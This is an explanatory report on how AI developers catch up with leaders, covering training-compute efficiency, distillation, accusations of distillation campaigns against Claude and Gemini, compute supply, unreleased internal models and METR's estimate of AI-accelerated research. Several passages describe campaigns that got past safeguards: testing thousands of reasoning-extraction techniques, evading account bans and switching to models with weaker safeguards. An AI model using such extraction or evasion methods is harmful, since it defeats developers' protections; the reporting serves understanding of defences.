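Alibaba needed an eleventh of the computing to train the newer model, a reduction of almost 50-fold a year. But running the tests cost about eleven times as much, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers. Scher considers this a minor issue, since a single task still costs very little. Shah disagrees when companies are paying for the work, because running costs then affect whether a model is worth using.

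Despite these objections, Shah's and Scher's views were fairly close. Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up and found factors of 16 to 26 reasonable, or slightly high, for progress measured on benchmarks. Scher's overall judgement was 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, rather than his own headline figure. Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A central estimate of 10 to 20 seems the most defensible, but at a factor of 2, the bottom of both ranges, a follower would save only about 30% of the computing in six months.

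### The forecast for September 2026

Scher and Shah both made forecasts that should have shown who was closer to being right. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Each predicted the least computation any developer would have used to reach a score of 65 by a year later.

| | Central forecast | 80% range | Saving in a year |
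|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

The date has passed, but nobody can settle the forecasts as worded. They refer to version 3.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis used only from September to December 2025. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the top models scored 50 or below on the next, much harder version, compared with 73 before. Even GPT-6 Astra scored only 61 in September 2026, so on a literal reading no model qualified.

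The old scores can't be converted in any simple way either. Artificial Analysis scored Alibaba's small model Qwen3.6 35B A3B at 32 under version 4.1.1, in *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*, and at 19 under version 4.3, in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*.

The same Qwen model allows a rough check. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, which reprints scores from Artificial Analysis, gives V3.2-Exp 32.9 points, and the site's *Qwen* (2026) gives the Qwen model 43.5. If both scores come from version 4.0, a model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token had clearly passed V3.2-Exp by late April 2026.

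How much computing it took depends on how much text Alibaba trained it on. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

By this rule, the model's training compute would match Shah's central forecast if Alibaba used about 17 trillion tokens, and Scher's if it used about 11 trillion. Alibaba had already used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 in 2024, so the true number is probably higher. Scher's estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B implies nearly 40 trillion. With that many tokens, the newer model would have taken about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a fifth of what V3.2-Exp took seven months earlier. That is more than either central forecast but within both ranges, and another small model may have matched V3.2-Exp with less. A 5-fold saving in seven months is much faster than 3-fold a year.

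### Using part of the model for each token

The rule of thumb shows why a model's design can save a follower so much computing. An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its layers into separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. The other experts do no computing for that token, in training or in use. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for each token, although all of them take up memory.

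A model can use a very small share of its parameters at a time. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek V4 Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token, less than 5%.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations to train on the same text. That comparison overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably also have been better than V3. The fair comparison is with a smaller dense model of the same quality as V3.

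The best-known figure for how cheaply a follower can train a model also comes from V3. DeepSeek's technical report says that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many people took the $5.576 million to be what the company had spent to catch up with OpenAI.

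The figure covers much less than that. The technical report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The experiments alone may have cost more than the final run. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing for experiments, and that even followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Catch-up efficiency has the same limitation because *C*(*t*) counts only the final run, so a follower's total costs may fall more slowly than *C*(*t*).

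DeepSeek's training run for R1 was probably about ten times cheaper than OpenAI's for o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little post-training. At V3's price per operation, o1 would have cost about $68 million. A tenfold saving is impressive, but it is far smaller than the gap between $6 million and the billions that OpenAI was spending as a company.

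### Better data and changes that depend on scale

Changes in model design can't explain most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI therefore attributes much of the gain to better data. Developers once trained on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter the text, adjust the mix of subjects and add text written by other models to teach particular skills. Supplying this data has become a large business, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

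The other explanation is that some improvements save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. A team led by Hans Gundlach compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the combined gain from all changes since the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Improvements that work equally well at every scale account for a combined gain of less than 10-fold, according to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*.

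If some algorithmic changes produce larger gains as training runs grow, a steady rate of progress can be partly an illusion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one such change looks like a series of new inventions as training runs get larger. It also helps a follower with a small budget less than it helps the leader. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest gains are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

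Both changes were public long before 2023, and today's leaders and followers already use them, so they can't account for much of the recent saving. Better data is a more likely cause. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Moonshot's success to steady work on data, algorithms and architecture "with far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI have. It argues that distillation from American models played a relatively small part at most.

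### Reinforcement learning, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Reinforcement learning has saved more computing than any other recent change in method. Epoch AI estimates that it improved early reasoning models' scores on tests such as GPQA Diamond by as much as pre-training with about ten times the computing would have. A follower can also add this training to a model it already has, without repeating the pre-training. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less computing.

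According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI made its flagship GPT-5 by expanding the post-training of a smaller model, and used less training computation in total than it had for GPT-4.5.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about a month after xAI released Grok 4. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Converted to an annual rate, a 5-fold saving in one month becomes a 5¹²-fold saving, or about 244 million-fold. They give this as an example of how the method can mislead, since no such improvement took place.

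OpenAI's o3 model had reached Grok 4's level on the ECI in April, three months before Grok 4 came out, so OpenAI was not catching up with xAI. The two companies had similar capabilities but had used very different amounts of computing, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both probably inefficient for their size. This supports Shah's case for separate rates. A third developer that matched Grok 4 and GPT-5 that August with as much computing as GPT-5 took would have used 80% less than xAI but the same amount as OpenAI.

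## How methods and knowledge pass between developers

Followers need less computing partly because they don't have to repeat all of the leader's research. They can read papers, download published models, hire people who worked for the leader, or train models on the leader's outputs. Sometimes just knowing that a rival has done something helps, because it shows that it's possible. Reasoning models spread through most of these channels in 2024 and 2025.

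### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems in writing before answering. Rivals had some warning, and SemiAnalysis points to a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and to OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing programs. By mid-2024, every major developer was publishing research on letting models use more computing power when they answer.

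OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. But the chart of AIME scores it published with o1 showed rivals that the approach worked and was worth scaling up. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba released one about a week later, both without a published method to follow. The two companies may have started before September, so the 69 days don't show how much the announcement alone sped them up.

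A developer that knows what worked for a competitor can run fewer experiments. Suppose ten ideas look equally promising and only one works. A developer that tries them one at a time needs 5.5 attempts on average, while a follower that knows which idea worked needs only one. Real followers know only roughly what the leader did, so they need more than one attempt. The saving still matters because AI companies use most of their computing for experiments.

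DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper describing the method. It had given its V3 model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers software can check. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek scored every solution against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, and right solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. DeepSeek trained an experimental version this way alone, without worked examples, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek first trained R1 itself on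 a few thousand worked examples, partly to make its reasoning readable.

DeepSeek's paper compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
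| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where software can check the answer and developers had plenty of practice problems. It was well behind on factual recall, which this kind of training does little to improve. On WeirdML, no open-weight model, including R1 and its May update, had caught up with o1-preview 11 months after o1-preview's release. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

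By the end of April 2025, xAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba had all built reasoning into their main models. The largest developers had probably begun this work before R1's paper appeared. Smaller teams gained more from R1's release because they could start from a working method and a free model.

### Papers, weights and people

Published designs can reach a rival's product within months. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published seven months earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that Chinese developers deliberately build on each other's work, so good methods become standard sooner. Researchers in the US and China used to run their experiments on Meta's Llama models and now mostly use Alibaba's Qwen, so they learn about the same few designs.

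Published weights are more useful than a paper alone, because other developers can fine-tune the model, distil it or study how it works. Rivals waited less than two weeks for the weights of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026 and, in *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July, along with a technical report. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company also published tools for running agents, and it claims that the new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same amount of computing.

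OpenAI and Anthropic can also read that report, but they publish much less about their own best models. Open publication therefore probably does more to keep followers level with each other than to bring them closer to the leader.

There is much less evidence about knowledge that passes through staff. Lambert describes people in Silicon Valley discussing their employers' latest technical secrets after work with friends at other companies. Nobody has measured how much this speeds up followers. Meta's hiring of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the summer of 2025 provides a rough test. They included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, which roughly halved the company's gap to the ECI record. The new staff presumably brought useful knowledge, but Meta also spent heavily on computing. Even with their help, Meta took most of a year to release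 the model and was still five months behind.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

Researchers call a model trained by distillation the student, and the model whose outputs it learns from the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the form that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Training minimises

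loss = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for answer *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The student then learns the right answer and also which mistakes are plausible. A rival that uses the teacher as an ordinary customer sees only the word "Canberra" and would have to ask many times to recover the other numbers. For this reason scaling01 says that real distillation requires access to the model itself, though people now use the word for training on text as well.

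A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers learns facts, format and style. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives almost no information about how to find it. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student can learn to imitate each step. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, producing grades that serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

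DeepSeek's R1 paper gives the clearest measurement of how much a model gains from training on another model's visible reasoning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 47.0% of AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, it solved 72.6%. This gain is close to a best case, because DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, R1 was far stronger than the Qwen model, and mathematics is the field that such training helps most. A developer whose own model is already close to the level of the model it learns from has less to gain.

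Imitation can also leave a student model poor at recovering from its own mistakes. The student practises on situations the teacher got into, and a strong teacher rarely makes the mistakes a weaker model does. Suppose the student has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that it never saw the teacher recover from. It completes a five-step problem without such a mistake 95% of the time, but a hundred-step job only 37% of the time. Most exam questions are short, so exam scores barely reflect the weakness. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on short hacking tasks, which fits this pattern but could have other causes. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem because the student practises on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

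### What American developers say their rivals did

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
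| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

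The other two developers in the September report are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and that MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company.

Most of these totals are well above the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its Qwen-based models, so the campaigns were large enough to matter. But an exchange is not the same as a training example, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. If any of those requests came from people testing Kimi, their results partly measured Claude. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoid that problem.

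Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no developer and said such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world.

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. It was slower to accuse Moonshot. A week after Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses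 top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The US government went further than Brockman. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm this. It says that only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it describes only Z.ai's attempts on Fable. Most of the requests that Moonshot passed on to Claude in those ten days went to Opus models.

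### How the accused responded

The developers have said little. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported on an earlier accusation in June. They quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely used technique and said that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also named three months later.

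China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations about K3 lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also pointed to the very short time between American and Chinese releases. K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5, which makes it implausible that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's outputs. But developers can distil late in training, so the short gap doesn't rule out some use of Fable.

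DeepSeek has given the most specific denial, though only for R1. It told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's training data included some web pages containing text written by those models. But Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that R1 was the product of a distillation attack, citing DeepSeek's own description of its use of external data. Both accounts could be partly right. Answers from OpenAI's models may have improved V3, but DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it.

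Outsiders can't check most of this. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claims about K3. Anthropic's September report contains far more detail, but the logs behind it are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and argues that distillation makes American export controls on chips look less effective than they are. Still, OpenAI and US government agencies have made similar accusations, and large-scale distillation by several Chinese developers seems very likely, though that doesn't establish how much it helped them.

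### Explaining the fast progress since late 2025

According to scaling01, Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than American developers on the Intelligence Index since some time between August and October 2025. The difference remains after correcting for the index's upper limit of 100. scaling01 suggests that possible reasons include distillation, training aimed at visible benchmarks, luck, and the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead.

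There is good evidence of training for benchmarks. The acceleration is clear on the Intelligence Index but much less so on the ECI. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend. Open-weight models are also much further behind on private tests than on public ones. So at least part of the acceleration seems specific to well-known kinds of test.

Following is easier than leading, which helps Chinese developers stay close. But this was already true before late 2025, so it doesn't explain why they sped up then. Some of the speedup could be a selection effect, because scaling01 looked at the two fastest-improving Chinese developers.

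The effect of distillation is harder to assess. The volume in Anthropic's reports rose from about 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September, but the lag did not clearly shrink in that time. That counts against distillation as the main cause, although the American developers may also have been moving faster. Lambert thought in February that distillation probably explained a large part of how open models keep up, but that it was becoming less relevant as reinforcement learning grew. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation.

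The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in mathematics and cybersecurity could be a sign of distillation, but training for popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern. Anthropic's research also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. If so, distillation should have narrowed K3's gap in cybersecurity too.

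Moonshot must also have done a good deal by itself. No one could learn from Claude's outputs how to design and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips and placed above it in Arena's web-development ranking, which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Alibaba introduced a model with 2.4 trillion parameters three days after K3's launch, so Moonshot was not the only Chinese developer able to train at that scale.

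Nobody has published an estimate of how much distillation contributed. Anthropic says it brings "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures in general don't quantify the contribution. Measuring it properly would require training the same large model with and without the teacher's outputs, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. For Kimi or GLM, only the accused companies could do that.

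### Whether countermeasures work

Hiding a model's reasoning stops other developers from copying the text, but they can still use the idea. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the day it released the model, and DeepSeek still released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later.

Keeping the reasoning hidden is also hard. One developer tested more than 12,000 techniques for exposing Claude's reasoning, each in a separate request. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A filter that stops nearly every attempt is not enough if an attacker can repeat the ones that succeed millions of times. Anthropic has since made it harder to expose the reasoning by altering a conversation. Google says it recognised the campaign against Gemini in real time and that its defences can degrade a student model trained on the outputs, though it has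 published no measurements of that effect.

Banning accounts slows a campaign but doesn't end it. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a newly released Claude model in less than 24 hours. Stricter identity checks would help, but they put off honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

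Restricting access to the model itself has the best record against distillation so far. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. But a developer can't sell such a model to most of its customers.

Safeguards for particular subjects have had a more limited effect. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its researchers then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. They were preparing GLM-5.3, which Anthropic later found could build complete exploits by itself.

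## What slows the loss of a lead

Developers have found no reliable way to stop rivals from copying them, so a lasting lead has to depend on something rivals can't copy. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because the best chips are scarce and expensive. A developer can also keep its best model private and use it to do research faster than anyone else.

### Computing power at the American developers

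Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The table gives December 2025 figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These figures include computing power for research, training and inference.

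The last column uses the earlier catch-up formula, with a 16-fold saving and 5-fold budget growth each year. It assumes that all five developers have equally good methods and use the same share of their chips for training.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Time needed to match OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8 days |
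| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1 month |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.5 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3 months |

Differences of this size can't explain who leads. Anthropic took the ECI record in June 2026, although it probably had about a third less computing power than OpenAI six months earlier. Google had nearly as much as OpenAI but hasn't held the record since December 2025. Moonshot overtook Meta even though Meta had about a million H100-equivalents.

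AI developers' computing fleets are growing too fast for one year's ranking to mean much. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers.

Anthropic's revenue, which it can use to pay for chips, is growing faster than OpenAI's. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth at about 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3- to 4-fold for OpenAI, but doubts whether Anthropic can keep up that rate as it gets larger. Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's expansion.

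Neither company owns much of the hardware it uses. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

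A developer with enough money can therefore rent a great deal of computing capacity that its rivals don't control. It can even rent from a rival, as Anthropic and Google now do by leasing some of SpaceX's data centres. An American developer keeps a computing advantage over other American developers only as long as it has more money to spend than they do.

### Export limits and chip supply

American export controls restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer short of computing power can't buy more as easily as an American one can. The size of the gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers is uncertain, because Epoch's estimates don't yet cover Chinese developers. In the best available comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, but those two are not China's richest developers.

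Huawei makes the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. In September, Epoch AI judged that Huawei will improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030, but that export controls limit its most important ways of scaling up.

If the gap in computing stays constant, so does the lag, but export controls could widen the gap. Suppose a leader starts with ten times the follower's computing and its budget grows 5-fold a year, while a chip shortage limits the follower's growth to 2.5-fold. The saving from following is again 16-fold a year.

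| Leader's model comes out | Gap in computing at that time | Time until the follower matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10-fold | 7.5 months |
| In one year | 20-fold | 10 months |
| In two years | 40-fold | 12 months |

If both budgets grew 5-fold, the follower would need about six months every time.

The measured lags don't show this pattern so far. Kimi's lag, counted to the day Moonshot published the weights, fell from 95 days for K3 in July to 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November. The other evidence on the trend is mixed. The controls may still have worked, since Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them.

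Chips also provide an advantage that a lag on a capability index doesn't measure. scaling01 points out that computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast they work. Two countries with equally good models would be far from equal if one had a million of Nvidia's latest chips and the other had only older, slower ones.

### Models that stay inside the company

Public rankings understate a developer's lead when its best model isn't on sale. Anthropic's staff were using some version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161, with an interval of 158 to 166. OpenAI held the public record at the time with GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored at least five points lower.

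Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but limited it to selected organisations. The public could not buy an Anthropic model about as capable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after the company's staff first had one.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was shorter than those 105 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, and Epoch's estimate for it in early July was also about 161. OpenAI's own staff presumably had GPT-5.5 Pro some time before its release. Comparing one company's internal model with another's public one exaggerates the lead, just as comparing two public models can hide it.

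Estimates of how long Chinese developers will take to match Mythos Preview also depend on the starting date. scaling01 counts from the announcement, because nobody outside the companies knows when most other models became available internally. Counting from Mythos Preview's internal release on 24 February would add six weeks.

Release delays are not new, as SemiAnalysis points out. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days, compared with an assumed 114 days for Fable 5. But progress is now faster, so a shorter delay can keep as much of it unreleased. GPT-4's delay amounted to 3.6 ECI points of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, while 114 days amount to 4.4 points at the current rate of 14.

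Developers held back more over the summer of 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. When it announced the broad release, it said it would at first limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" the same month. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to sell it. Anthropic said Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so an unreleased model may not be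 a finished product.

By November the hidden gap had apparently become much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and gave no scores. But an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

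In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier mainly because American developers were holding back better models, and predicted that the release of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would end any talk of catching up. Both models came out in early September and scored 164 and 166 on the ECI, against 155.5 for K3, so the hidden lead was real. But it shrank quickly once the models were public. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro seven weeks later, on 23 October. Its weights were not yet public, but on that day the model was only 52 days behind on the Progress Index.

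Keeping a model internal might preserve the lead for longer, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use. But the developer then has to compete for customers using a weaker model, which followers will match sooner. The strategy is worthwhile only if the hidden model is worth more inside the company than on the market, and its most valuable internal use is probably research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

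The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI speeds up its developer's research comes from METR's examination of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

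METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and the result depends on how METR analysed it:

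| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative assumptions are about how task difficulty is distributed, and most fitted the data about equally well. Leaving out the recent internal models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace did not otherwise change.

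METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the wide range, and adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about open-ended work.

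### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

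Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. A model's capability depends on training computation and the quality of the methods, so if computation isn't growing any faster, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra, who is at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

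Developing new methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must go 4 to 9 times as fast for new methods to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate of the required speed-up to about 10 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

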